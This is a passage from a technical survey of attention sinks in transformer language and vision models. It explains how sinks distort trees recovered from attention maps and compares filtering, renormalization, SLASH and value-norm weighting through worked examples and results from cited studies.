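The bound weakens quickly as attention spreads out. With the same $\delta$ and $V$ but a sink share of 56.3%, the average for the first position in GPT-2, the bound is about 0.87. At a share of 50% it is 1.1, which is longer than the longest value vector and so excludes nothing. At such shares, cancellation is possible, and only measuring the sink's value vector directly can show whether it occurs.

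An empty sink also doesn't guarantee that a head is idle, because it only limits the output to $\varepsilon V$. In head A, even if BOS has a zero value vector, the update to S2 is more than four times as long as the update to S4, so whether the head is idle has to be decided separately for each row.

### What the tests found in vision transformers

Fesser and colleagues applied the measurements to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In DINOv2-G, a large image model from Meta, the sinks formed two clusters. In early and middle layers, most had value vectors less than 0.2 times the usual length. In deeper layers, a second cluster had value vectors of ordinary length and updates with a stable rank close to 1. A single model can therefore contain both kinds of sink, so a rule that deletes all sinks or keeps them all will treat some of them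 incorrectly.

To check these labels, they changed the values of sinks in pretrained models while keeping the attention weights fixed. Setting a no-op sink's value to zero hardly affected the final patch vectors, while giving it an ordinary patch's value disrupted them. Setting a broadcast sink's value to zero had a large effect, but replacing it with the value of a sink from a different image had much less effect than replacing it with an ordinary patch's value.

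The tested broadcast sinks therefore seem to add roughly the same vector whatever the image shows. The model needs such a sink, but the sink holds little information about the particular input, so an edge to it in a recovered structure doesn't show how the parts of that input are related.

In the small broadcast model, the swap identified which layer transferred content when attention weights could not. In one trained version, both layers gave the source token more than 90% of their attention, and setting its value to zero in either layer did great damage. Yet when Fesser and colleagues swapped in the source value from another sequence, only the swap in layer 2 transferred that sequence's content. The change it produced had a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the expected change, compared with 0.16 for layer 1.

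They also trained image models with and without the gate that Qiu and colleagues proposed. The gate reduced no-op sinks from 0.25 to 0.00 per image but increased broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. The drop in no-op sinks depends on the counting rule, which requires at least 90% of tokens to give the sink half of their attention. If the rule requires this of every token, the model without a gate has at most 0.02 no-op sinks per image, so there are almost none to remove. Broadcast sinks still increase under the stricter rule, from 0.02 to 1.56 per image.

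Each of these figures comes from a single training run. The classification also uses value vectors from before the gate, so some apparent broadcast sinks may belong to heads that the gate has almost shut off. Even so, a researcher who finds a sink in a gated model shouldn't assume it is empty.

All of this evidence is from images, and the difference in architecture matters because vision transformers have no causal mask, so any patch can collect information from the whole image. In a GPT-style model, the causal mask prevents the first token from collecting information from later text, but later delimiters and punctuation can collect information from the text before them.

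### Content stored at punctuation

Some language models seem to store content at punctuation marks. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) describes experiments that set the vectors of selected tokens to zero while a model answers questions. In layers 7 to 11 of GPT-2, performance stayed high when almost every token was zeroed except periods and question marks, but collapsed when only those marks were zeroed.

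Part of this result is unsurprising if the question mark comes near the end of the prompt, since a causal model has to move the relevant information to the end of the text before it can answer. The result also doesn't hold for every model. In a DeepSeek model, punctuation was sufficient in the first and last layers but necessary only in the first. In Gemma, it was sufficient in layers 12, 15 and 17 but never both sufficient and necessary in the same layer.

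*LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that deleting punctuation and common function words from prompts consistently lowered scores on MMLU and on BABILong, a test of reasoning over facts scattered through long texts. The paper interprets this as evidence that models store context at these "filler" tokens. But deletion is a less precise test than zeroing vectors because it also changes the wording of the prompt, and a model may do worse on unusual text even if the deleted tokens stored no context.

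Indirect evidence suggests that language models also have sinks with long value vectors. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to recognise false answers from sink scores alone. The highest-scoring tokens were mostly special tokens, spaces, punctuation and simple markers of the answer's format. In the middle layers of Llama 3.2 3B, the scores that most influenced the classifier coincided with large differences between false and correct answers in the length of the attention output.

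Binkowski and colleagues conclude that only some sinks are "computationally active", meaning they receive high attention and have a long value vector. The pattern didn't hold in some layers, and they point out that it is a correlation. This result is a reason to measure the value vectors of punctuation sinks, but it doesn't establish that any particular comma holds part of an answer.

### Reasoning steps stored at commas

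The clearest case of reasoning steps at uninformative tokens comes from a very small model. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer causal transformer with one attention head per layer to write out the path from the root of a binary tree to a goal node. Each prompt lists the edges of a 16-node tree, then the goal and the root. The model was correct on 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

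The model works backwards from the goal. In the first layer, the head copies each edge's parent node to the token for the child node. In each later layer, the head at the last token of the prompt looks up the current node and copies its parent, moving one level up the tree. With six layers, the model can climb at most five edges this way.

For longer paths, the model carries out the same process in parallel at other positions, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens. These are commas, or tokens whose information the model has already copied elsewhere, and the model uses them as working memory. (Vision transformer researchers use the same name for extra tokens they add to the input.) If the last token holds the path B–C–G and a comma holds A–E–B, the model can join them at B to get A–E–B–C–G.

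Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account in two ways. A linear probe on the vectors at register tokens after layer 4 recovered the expected partial paths with an F1 score of 92.8%. They then replaced those vectors with vectors from other trees, which had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, very little at five, and a significant effect beyond that. The register tokens therefore matter when the goal is too far away for the main process to reach in the available layers. On long paths, the model also favours children of the current node that have children of their own.

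Deleting every comma from this model's attention data would remove real steps of the reasoning. The extracted tree would lose the link between the last token and the partial path at the comma, and the model uses that link to choose its next node.

Brinkmann and colleagues didn't measure whether the register tokens are attention sinks, and a token can store a partial path without drawing attention from many others. Filtering by sink score might therefore keep register tokens that filtering by token type would remove. The result shows that such storage can happen, but it doesn't establish that it is common. The model is very different from a modern language model, since it has only 1.2 million parameters and uses separate tokens for parents and children. The analysis also covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root.

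### Image sinks that matter in one model family

How much a sink contributes can depend on the model family, even when the attention looks the same. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied ten vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They looked for image tokens outside the object in question that received at least 100 times the attention they would get if attention to the image were spread evenly. Seven of the ten had strong sinks of this kind.

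They took the layer where these sinks were strongest and compared the sinks' share of the attention to the image with the length of the sinks' contribution divided by the length of the full attention output. They also measured the cosine similarity between the output with that contribution and the output without it.

| Model | Share of image attention | Contribution to output | Similarity without sinks |
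|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.999 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.994 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.991 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.983 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.02 |

In the first four models, the sinks' value vectors were less than a tenth as long as those of a typical image token, so the sinks contributed little to the output despite receiving a large share of the attention. In Gemma-4, the sinks' value vectors had ordinary lengths and dominated the output. A sink's contribution can exceed 1 because other tokens can partly cancel it.

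Gemma-4 differs because most of its layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. The question comes too late in the prompt for these layers to reach the usual text sink at the start, so a few image tokens act as sinks instead. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the image so that the whole prompt fitted in the window, between 37% and 49% of the question's attention moved to the text before the image, and the strongest image token lost at least two thirds of the attention it had received.

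Zhang and colleagues also edited the keys of the image sinks to stop them from attracting attention. In the four models without such a window, the attention went back to the text sink, and accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. In Gemma-4, the same edit hardly reduced attention to the sinks but sometimes changed the model's output noticeably. The size of this change varied greatly between benchmarks, and the researchers didn't trace why.

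A sink's share of the output can mislead if it is the only measurement. In the same four models, the text sink was the first token, and it supplied between 38% and 66% of the output's length. The heads could still be nearly idle, because a short value vector can make up most of an output that is itself very short. Comparing the sink's value vector with those of other tokens, as Fesser and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

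Zhang and colleagues also show that deleting tokens above an attention threshold can remove relevant ones. InternVL3-8B has no strong image sinks, and 85% of its tokens above the 100-fold threshold were inside the object that the question asked about. Deleting all tokens above the threshold reduced the share of images whose most-attended token was on the object from 62% to 50%. In structure recovery, the equivalent mistake is to delete the correct parent because many items attend to it.

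Some tokens with unusually large activations can be removed with little loss of accuracy. In *When Graph Tokens Sink*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that receive a graph as a sequence of tokens. In one of them, LLaGA, the two tokens with the largest activations were always padding, which fills unused positions. Removing both lowered accuracy on one data set only from 88.4% to 88.0%, while removing two random tokens of other kinds lowered it to 80.5% on average. However, they identified these sinks by activation size, and the sinks didn't always receive the most attention.

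### A decision procedure

The first step is to measure the length of the candidate's transformed value vector relative to the other tokens' vectors in the same head. The cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.5 are a reasonable starting point, but they come from image models and need checking in each language model. If the model has a gate, the measurement has to include the gate's value.

If the ratio isn't clearly small, the next step is to change the value while leaving the attention weights alone, first by setting it to zero and then by swapping in the value of the corresponding token from another text. The combined result suggests how to treat the token:

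| Effect of zeroing | Effect of swapping | Likely role | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Empty destination | Exclude it as a parent |
| Large | Small | Same update in every text | Exclude it as a parent, but don't call the head idle |
| Large | Large | Holds content from this text | Keep it and find out what it holds |

A small effect is weaker evidence than a large one because the model may hold the same information in several places. The procedure also works differently for first tokens, delimiters and punctuation, because they differ in what information they can collect.

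In a causal model, a BOS token has the same vector in every text, so researchers can always exclude it as a parent. Its value vector still matters for deciding whether a head is idle. If the first token is part of the content, as in GPT-2's usual input, it can hold its own content but nothing from later tokens. That token should stay in the tree as a node, and its incoming edges need the tests above. BERT's [CLS] can attend to the whole text, so the causal-mask argument doesn't apply to it.

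A chat-template marker that has only fixed text before it is the same in every prompt, so a causal model can't use it to store anything about the question. A delimiter that follows some content, such as a separator or line break, can collect that content. Where it attends in earlier layers helps show whether it does. BERT's [SEP] attends mostly to itself and the other [SEP], which suggests that it collects little. If a swap changes the output, the attention weight on the delimiter should count towards the segment whose content the delimiter holds.

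Periods and commas need the most caution, because they follow content and the same mark can play different roles in different places. Researchers should test individual occurrences in each layer and keep any they haven't tested. If a period holds no content, they should leave it out before averaging attention over its sentence, so that it doesn't inflate the sentence's weight. If it does hold content, they need to find out where that content came from. Often the source will be the sentence that the period closes, but the commas in Brinkmann and colleagues' model held paths from elsewhere in the tree, which only a probe or the comma's own attention in earlier layers could identify.

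## Removing sink tokens and renormalizing the rest

Once tests have shown that a sink is empty, a researcher can take its weight out of the attention data. Filtering does this by deleting the sink token's column or by discarding a whole head. Renormalization then divides what is left of each row by its sum:

$$\tilde\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1-\lambda_i}$$

Researchers often combine these operations, but each affects the extracted tree differently.

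### Repairing head A

Without the BOS column, head A of the worked example has these weights, with the renormalized values in brackets:

| | S1 | S2 | S3 | Most-attended item | Correct parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **S2** | 0.30 (1.00) | | | S1 | S1 |
| **S3** | 0.15 (0.75) | 0.05 (0.25) | | S1 | S1 |
| **S4** | 0.02 (0.20) | 0.06 (0.60) | 0.02 (0.20) | S2 | S2 |

Deleting BOS turns a star with no correct edges into a tree with all three correct edges. Renormalization adds nothing here. It is undefined for S1, which gives all its attention to BOS, but S1 is the root and needs no parent.

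Deletion works because BOS lies outside the tree. In the version without BOS, where the sink falls on S1, deleting the sink's column removes a real node's incoming links. S2 then has no possible parent, S3 attaches wrongly to S2, and only S4 gets the correct parent. Deletion therefore lowers the UUAS from 67% to 33%. GPT-2's sink depends on position, so putting an extra token before the text would probably move the sink from the first item to that token and make deletion safe.

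### Adding an idle head

Head B is idle. It gives BOS at least 98% of every row, and most of the remainder goes to the most recent item when there is a choice:

| | BOS | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **S2** | 0.99 | 0.01 | | |
| **S3** | 0.98 | 0.004 | 0.016 | |
| **S4** | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.008 |

Suppose a researcher deletes BOS from both heads and averages them. The result depends on whether each head is renormalized before the averaging:

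| Possible edge | Average of filtered weights | Average of renormalized weights |
|---|---|---|
| S3 to S1 (correct) | 0.077 | 0.475 |
| S3 to S2 | 0.033 | 0.525 |
| S4 to S1 | 0.011 | 0.150 |
| S4 to S2 (correct) | 0.031 | 0.350 |
| S4 to S3 | 0.014 | 0.500 |

Filtering alone recovers all three edges. Renormalizing each head before averaging recovers only the edge from S2 to S1, which is always right because S2 can attach only to S1. In S4's row, renormalization multiplies head A's weights by 10 and head B's by 100, so a leftover weight of 0.008 in head B becomes 0.80. Averaging before renormalizing avoids this problem because the whole averaged row then has a single divisor.

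Every filtered weight still contains the factor $1-\lambda_i$, so an average of filtered weights counts each head in proportion to $1-\lambda$. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* treats this factor as an implicit gate and uses its mean over all tokens as the head's importance score. Over the rows for S2, S3 and S4, the score is 0.20 for head A and 0.013 for head B, so head A counts about 15 times as much. Renormalizing each head sets both scores to 1, so the two heads count equally and the information about their importance is lost.

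The gate can't compensate for a large number of idle heads. In the earlier example with one active head and eleven idle ones, S3 still wrongly scores higher than S2 as S4's parent after the BOS column is removed, by 0.082 to 0.059. Renormalizing each head widens the gap to 0.74 against 0.15, and only discarding the idle heads gives the right parent.

It is less clear how many heads a researcher can safely discard. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* cites Sandoval-Segura and colleagues and Sok and colleagues for the claim that models keep their accuracy with over 25% of heads zeroed. That figure is too high for a general rule, given the results of both studies described earlier.

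### When renormalization can't change the tree

Within one head, renormalization never changes which parent a token attends to most, because dividing every weight in a row by the same positive number preserves their order.

A similar result holds for a whole tree if the root is fixed, every other token chooses one parent from its own row, and the tree's score is the sum of the logarithms of the chosen weights. Let $p(i)$ be the parent of token $i$. After renormalization, the score is

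$$\sum_{i \neq \text{root}} \log \tilde\alpha_{i,p(i)} = \sum_{i \neq \text{root}} \log \alpha_{i,p(i)} \;-\; \sum_{i \neq \text{root}} \log(1-\lambda_i)$$

Every possible tree uses each row except the root's exactly once, so the last sum is the same for all of them. Renormalization therefore adds the same constant to every tree's score and doesn't change which tree is best.

Under a causal mask, this also holds for sums of raw weights, because the best tree there simply takes each row's heaviest link.

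### When it can

In a bidirectional model, two tokens may each want the other as parent, and one of them has to give way. The sum of raw weights then favours the row with the smaller sink share. Suppose X and Y can attach to each other or to a root R, and a head leaves these weights after filtering:

| | To R | To the other token | Sink share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| **Y** | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

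Attaching X to R and Y to X gives a total of 0.32, which is higher than the 0.28 for attaching Y to R and X to Y. After renormalization, the totals are 0.80 and 1.20, so the second tree scores higher. Summing the logarithms of the weights instead gives the second tree the higher score both before and after renormalization.

Taking logarithms doesn't help if the algorithm chooses one arrow per column. In the spanning trees of Htut and colleagues, arrows run from the attending word to the attended word, and every word except the root needs one incoming arrow. A tree can therefore use one row several times and another not at all, so the correction for sink share no longer cancels. Htut and colleagues also sum the rows of a split word's pieces instead of averaging them, so the row for a two-token word has about twice the total weight of the row for a one-token word.

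The symmetrized product has the same problem, because renormalization divides each score by the factors for both words:

$$\tilde s_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}\,\alpha_{ji}}{(1-\lambda_i)(1-\lambda_j)}$$

Renormalization can repair a tree. The weights given earlier for "dogs chase small cats" left out the special tokens and summed to 1, and their product produced the correct tree. If "chase" had given 96% of its attention to [SEP], and "dogs" only 10%, the product for "chase" and "cats" would fall below the product for "dogs" and "cats" without renormalization, making one of the three edges wrong. Renormalization restores the original weights and the correct tree. This error requires a large imbalance, since the share of attention that "dogs" gives to the words must be more than 21 times the share that "chase" gives to them.

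Renormalization also helps when a method compares different texts. In the earlier example with sink shares of 0.50 and 0.90, a useful statement had weights of 0.30 and 0.06. After renormalization it has a weight of 0.60 in both texts, so a nearest-neighbour probe would match it across them. But rows from idle heads would also enter the comparison at full weight, so the probe would need a way to exclude them.

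### What researchers have done

Studies of grammar in attention have excluded special tokens since at least 2019. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) counts how often a translation model's head gives its largest weight to a grammatically related word, ignoring the end-of-sequence token. Htut et al. followed this precedent by removing the markers at the start and end of each sentence from BERT and RoBERTa. Ravishankar et al. and Samuel et al. removed [CLS] and [SEP] before multiplying each attention matrix by its transpose. Neither of the last two papers describes renormalizing the remaining weights, so differences in the share of attention given to sinks probably still affected the products.

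Clark and colleagues also ignored [CLS] and [SEP], but reported that this did not significantly change the accuracy of most heads. This is surprising because over half the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to [SEP].

Deleting a token outside the tree can't lower the accuracy of the most-attended rule. It changes the prediction only in rows where that token got the most attention, and those predictions were already wrong. The gain from removing a sink is therefore the proportion of rows in which it got the most attention, multiplied by the proportion of those rows in which the second most-attended token is correct.

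A small gain from removing [SEP] can mean that a specialised head rarely puts [SEP] first for the words it handles, as with direct objects in head 8-10. It can also mean that the head often puts [SEP] first but its next choice is seldom right, as the no-op account predicts. Clark and colleagues gave no figures that would distinguish the two explanations. Their remark also concerns individual grammatical relations. The effect on a whole tree could be larger, because many of its words fall outside a head's speciality.

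Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020), in *A Primer in BERTology*, object to deletion for a different reason. They argue that if attention to special tokens matters when the model runs, conclusions drawn from attention between words alone aren't justified. They point out that [CLS] may hold a summary of the sentence, so part of the tree could be stored there and be missing from the word-to-word weights.

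This objection is strongest against negative findings. If a head fails to recover a tree after [CLS] is deleted, the missing edges might have run through [CLS]. The objection is weaker against positive findings, because deleting [CLS] doesn't create the correct edges that remain. It is also weak when value measurements and swaps have shown that the deleted token is empty.

#### Filtering the first token in GPT-2

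Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, filtered GPT-2's attention on 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. On average, 57% of the attention went to the first token, and some heads gave it more than 97%. They left this attention out but didn't rescale each row. To measure how well a head follows grammar, they divided the remaining weight on grammatically related pairs by all the remaining weight:

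$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\,d_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is 1 if a grammatical relation connects the two tokens and 0 otherwise. Idle rows have little weight left, so they contribute little to the result. For the correct edges of the worked example, the formula gives 0.85 for head A and 0.82 for both heads together. Renormalizing each row first would lower the figure for both heads to 0.61.

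For entropy, which requires weights that sum to 1, they did renormalize. They skipped every token that gave more than 90% of its attention to the first one, so that tiny leftover weights wouldn't have a disproportionate influence. In the worked example, this rule drops all three rows of head B and keeps those of head A, so even the average of renormalized heads recovers the correct tree. S4's row in head A is kept only because its sink share is exactly 0.90; at 0.91, the rule would have left S4 without a parent.

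Since these sentences had no BOS token, the filter also removed genuine links to the first word of each sentence. A good score after filtering doesn't always reflect grammar either. The best head, with an alignment of 0.42, attended to the previous token, and 42% of tokens in the corpus are grammatically related to a neighbour.

### A before-and-after comparison on images

The clearest comparison of attention with and without its sinks comes from vision-language models. Zhang and colleagues used questions about images in which a box marks the object in question, so they could check whether the most-attended image token fell on it. They detected sinks by comparing the direction of each image token's key with that of the text sink's key, after subtracting the mean image key from both. In the four models with strong sinks and no attention window, editing the sinks' keys had these effects:

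| Model | Top image token on the object, before | After | Text sink's share, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 47% | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% | 41% | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0% | 72% | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0% | 16% | 0.40 | 0.51 |

The object came first more often because the sinks no longer outranked it, not because it gained attention. Deleting BOS repairs head A in the same way. Deleting the sinks from a saved map would probably have had much the same effect. Pixtral's 16% shows that the next-ranked token can still be wrong in most cases.

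The cleaned maps were also better for choosing which part of an image to enlarge. When a model became uncertain during its reasoning, Zhang and colleagues had it enlarge the most-attended region of the image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the enlarged region missed the object in 78% of cases with the original map and in 10% with the cleaned one. Across 28 combinations of model and benchmark, enlarging a region raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points with the original map and 4.1 with the cleaned one, and the whole difference came from models with sinks.

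Removing sink tokens and renormalizing the rest can do harm in a model that has no strong sinks. In Qwen3-VL-2B, this edit reduced the share of top tokens on the object from 28% to 23% and the accuracy from 68% to 61%, because the detector also selected tokens only weakly similar to a sink. It is therefore worth checking that a model has strong sinks before removing them.

Finding one object is easier than recovering a tree, where every item needs its own parent. The results support deleting sinks to reveal links that the sinks outrank, but they don't cover renormalization or averaging heads.

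### SLASH: reducing the sink inside the model

*SLASH the Sink* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies a related correction while the model runs. Its method, SLASH (Structural Attention Sharpening), is for questions about graphs. The prompt contains a list of the graph's edges as pairs of numbers, such as (0,1) (0,3) (2,3), and a question, for example whether the graph contains a cycle.

#### The pattern and its dilution

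In some middle-layer heads, tokens attend to earlier tokens that describe edges from the same source node. When the prompt lists each node's edges together, this attention forms triangular blocks along the diagonal of the attention matrix, a pattern Liu and colleagues call a sawtooth. They conclude that the model reconstructs the graph internally, but that the sink dilutes the reconstruction.

The pattern is weaker evidence of reconstruction than it looks. When the edges are grouped by source, tokens from the same node are also close together in the text, so a head that attends to nearby tokens could produce a similar pattern. Recovering the graph would also require links between nodes, but the reference table only marks which tokens belong to the same source.

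To describe the dilution, they split a head's output for token $i$ into the sink's part and the rest:

$$h_i = \lambda_i v_0 + (1-\lambda_i)\,h_i^{\text{topo}}$$

Here $v_0$ is the sink's value vector, and $h_i^{\text{topo}}$ is the renormalized sum of the values from related tokens. The formula ignores attention to unrelated tokens, which was about 10% to 11% of the total in Llama-3.1-8B and 17% to 22% in Qwen3-8B. If tokens $k$ and $l$ have the same sink share, subtracting their outputs cancels the sink's part:

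$$\|h_k - h_l\| = (1-\lambda)\,\|h_k^{\text{topo}} - h_l^{\text{topo}}\|$$

With a sink share of 0.90, the outputs are only a tenth as far apart as they would be without the sink. The Dirichlet energy, a standard measure of how much neighbouring nodes differ, depends on squared distances, so it falls to 1%. This applies only to the head's own output, before the model adds it to the residual stream. All distances shrink by the same factor, so the head's update becomes weaker but the relative arrangement of the outputs doesn't change.

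#### The redistribution rule

SLASH multiplies the sink's weight by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and shares the freed weight among the other tokens in proportion to what they already have:

$$\alpha'_{i0} = \gamma\lambda_i, \qquad \alpha'_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{1-\gamma\lambda_i}{1-\lambda_i} \quad (j>0)$$

Each row still sums to 1. Setting $\gamma = 1$ changes nothing, and setting $\gamma = 0$ is the same as deleting the sink and renormalizing. The fraction is also the factor by which distances between outputs grow, again assuming equal sink shares.

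With $\gamma = 0.5$, S4's row in head A becomes 0.45 for BOS, 0.11 for S1, 0.33 for S2 and 0.11 for S3. The order of S1, S2 and S3 is unchanged, as it must be within one row, but BOS still has more weight than S2, the correct parent. S2 ranks first only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.42. Partial removal therefore has no advantage over excluding BOS as a parent when extracting a tree.

Partial removal doesn't solve the problem of idle heads either. In head B, the same $\gamma$ multiplies the leftover weights for S4 by about 50. Averaging the two heads after this change and ignoring BOS still gives a tree with only one correct edge.

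#### Choosing heads and the factor

Liu and colleagues first select heads with complex attention tables. They measure complexity with an entropy computed from the table's singular values, which show how much of the table follows each of several independent patterns. A head whose rows all put their full weight on BOS has only one pattern and an entropy of 0. A head in which each token attends sharply to a different token scores high, even though its row entropy is low.

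They then compare each remaining head with the reference table. They keep only the largest weights, as many as the reference table has links, fill small gaps, and compute

$$C = (1-E_{\text{in}})(1-E_{\text{out}})$$

where $E_{\text{in}}$ is the fraction of reference links that the head misses and $E_{\text{out}}$ is the fraction of other cells that it fills. An automatic threshold picks the best heads. In the main experiments, they apply the rule to every head in any layer that contains one.

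They choose $\gamma$ separately for each model and task by trying ten values, from 0.1 to 1.0, on 100 examples. They reject full removal on theoretical grounds, because the sink may protect the model from over-mixing, and don't include it among the ten values. The experiments therefore don't establish that partial removal works better.

#### Results

The table shows average accuracy on nine kinds of graph question.

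| Model | Original | With SLASH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.085 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.282 | 0.352 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.151 | 0.195 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.174 | 0.367 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.202 | 0.298 |

The averages combine very different results. Qwen3-8B's accuracy at detecting cycles rose from 0.395 to 0.905, but its accuracy on three other tasks stayed at zero. Llama-3.1-8B got worse at putting nodes in a valid order, falling from 0.060 to 0.022. Scores hardly changed for models that other researchers had previously fine-tuned on graph questions, and Liu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already sharpened their attention. Many scores were exactly the same with and without SLASH, as would happen if the calibration chose $\gamma = 1$.

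Liu and colleagues also tested five sets of yes-or-no questions about molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Some of the gains from SLASH may have little to do with graph structure. Qwen3-8B scored 0.003 on the questions about HIV without SLASH, which suggests that it rarely answered in the required form. With SLASH it scored 0.670. Four setups scored exactly 0.430 on whether a molecule can enter the brain: Llama-3.1-8B without SLASH, Qwen3-8B with it, and Qwen3-14B with and without it. This would happen if the models gave the same answer to every question.

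The choice of heads also raises doubt about whether SLASH works by sharpening the heads that contain the graph. If it did, editing only those heads should be enough. In Qwen3-8B, that lowered accuracy on cycles from 0.395 to 0.143, while editing every head in the same layers raised it to 0.905. Liu and colleagues think that editing single heads disrupts how they work together within a layer. Alternatively, weakening the sink across a whole layer may change the model's behaviour in some more general way.

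SLASH also helped when the prompt didn't group edges by source. It was less reliable on a sentiment task that used grammatical trees as graphs, where accuracy fell from 0.638 to 0.583 for Llama-3.1-8B and rose from 0.513 to 0.613 for Qwen3-8B. These experiments evaluate the models' answers and don't compare trees extracted before and after the correction.

### Why editing a map differs from changing the model

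Deleting a column from a saved attention table has no effect on the model, which has already finished its computation. Blocking the sink while the model runs is different. If a head can't attend to the sink, its softmax is taken over the other tokens alone, and the new weights are exactly the renormalized ones:

$$\frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \neq \text{sink}} e^{z_{il}}} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1-\lambda_i}$$

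Removing the sink and renormalizing the remaining weights makes idle heads active. Suppose the BOS value in head B is zero and the items' transformed values have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Blocking BOS then increases the length of the update to S4 from 0.008 to 0.81. Fesser and colleagues saw this kind of damage when they removed the sink from their small no-op model. Later layers receive the altered vectors and compute new attention weights from them, so the equation describes only the first layer where the sink is blocked.

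The attention freed by removing a sink can also move to another sink. *VisiPruner* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) removed the image sinks from one example before the first layer of LLaVA-v1.5 7B, a vision-language model. In the layer examined, these tokens had held 0.053 of the attention. After the removal, the attention on text sinks in the system prompt rose by 0.051, about 95% of the freed weight. This is a single example, but Zhang and colleagues found the same movement towards the text sink in four newer models.

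Other experiments by Fan and colleagues indicate that in some layers spare attention has to go somewhere, but which token receives it matters little. When they stopped text tokens from attending to the image in the first two layers, accuracy on a set of image questions fell from 61.95% to 57.41%. When they moved all of that attention onto a single image token, accuracy stayed between 61.55% and 61.98%, depending on the token. In the middle layers, the same merging reduced accuracy to 49.42%, lower than the 51.73% they got by blocking the image altogether. Attention in those layers carries content, so redirecting it to an arbitrary token lowers accuracy.

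New sinks can form when existing ones are masked. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that masking the sinks of vision transformers one after another led substitute tokens to develop massive activations, and suggests that each sink normally keeps the others from growing. Su and colleagues describe a method that uses this behaviour by moving the sink's activations to a dedicated extra token, which then absorbs the spare attention. They also describe methods that reduce the sink's weight and leave the other weights unchanged, so that the row sums to less than 1.

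Removing sink tokens harms some types of model more than others. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that it can severely harm models that write from left to right, but causes only small losses in masked diffusion models, which fill in a text over several passes. Sinks in masked diffusion models move, appear and vanish between passes, so a researcher has to find them again at each pass.

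Running the model unchanged and filtering the saved attention weights is therefore a safer way to recover the tree behind its normal answer. If an experiment blocks a sink during the run, the researcher needs to check the new attention tables for sinks before extracting a tree.

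## Weighting attention by the size of the value vector

Filtering requires deciding which tokens are sinks, and a mistake either leaves a sink in the data or deletes part of the tree. Value-norm weighting is meant to avoid that decision by keeping every token and multiplying each attention weight by the length of the transformed value vector it scales. A token with a high attention weight but a very short transformed value vector then ranks lower.

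### From weights to lengths

The method comes from Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. In BERT, each value vector includes a constant vector $b_V$, called a bias. They fold this bias and both matrices into one function:

$$f(x_j) = (x_j W_V + b_V)\,W_O$$

Multiplying by $W_O$ before the sum gives the same result as multiplying afterwards, so a head's update to token $i$ is

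$$u_i = \Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j\Big) W_O = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

The update is a sum of one vector per token, and the method measures each token's contribution by the length of its vector. Attention weights are never negative, so this length is

$$\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\| = \alpha_{ij}\,\|f(x_j)\|$$

A table of these lengths can replace the attention table in any extraction rule described earlier. Its rows don't sum to 1, and a row from an idle head contains only small numbers.

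To combine the heads of a layer, Kobayashi and colleagues add the vectors first and then take the length:

$$c_{ij} = \Big\|\sum_h \alpha^{(h)}_{ij}\, f^{(h)}(x_j)\Big\|$$

Summing the heads' vectors before measuring the length matches what the layer does, since it adds those vectors together. Adding the lengths instead gives an equal or larger number. If two heads contribute vectors of length 0.5 in opposite directions, the layer receives nothing from that token, but the lengths add up to 1.

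The order also matters for the earlier example with one active head and eleven idle ones, where averaging made S3 the parent of S4 instead of S2. Suppose every item's transformed vector has length 1, BOS's has length 0.05, and the vectors from different heads are perpendicular:

| Contribution to S4 | BOS | S1 | S2 (correct) | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths added over 12 heads | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
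| Length of the summed vectors | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.28 |

Small perpendicular vectors add up slowly, so the idle heads' shared bias towards S3 no longer outweighs the active head. If the vectors from different heads pointed the same way, the two rows of the table would be identical and S3 would still rank first. How much the method helps with idle heads therefore depends on the model's value vectors.

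### Special tokens in BERT

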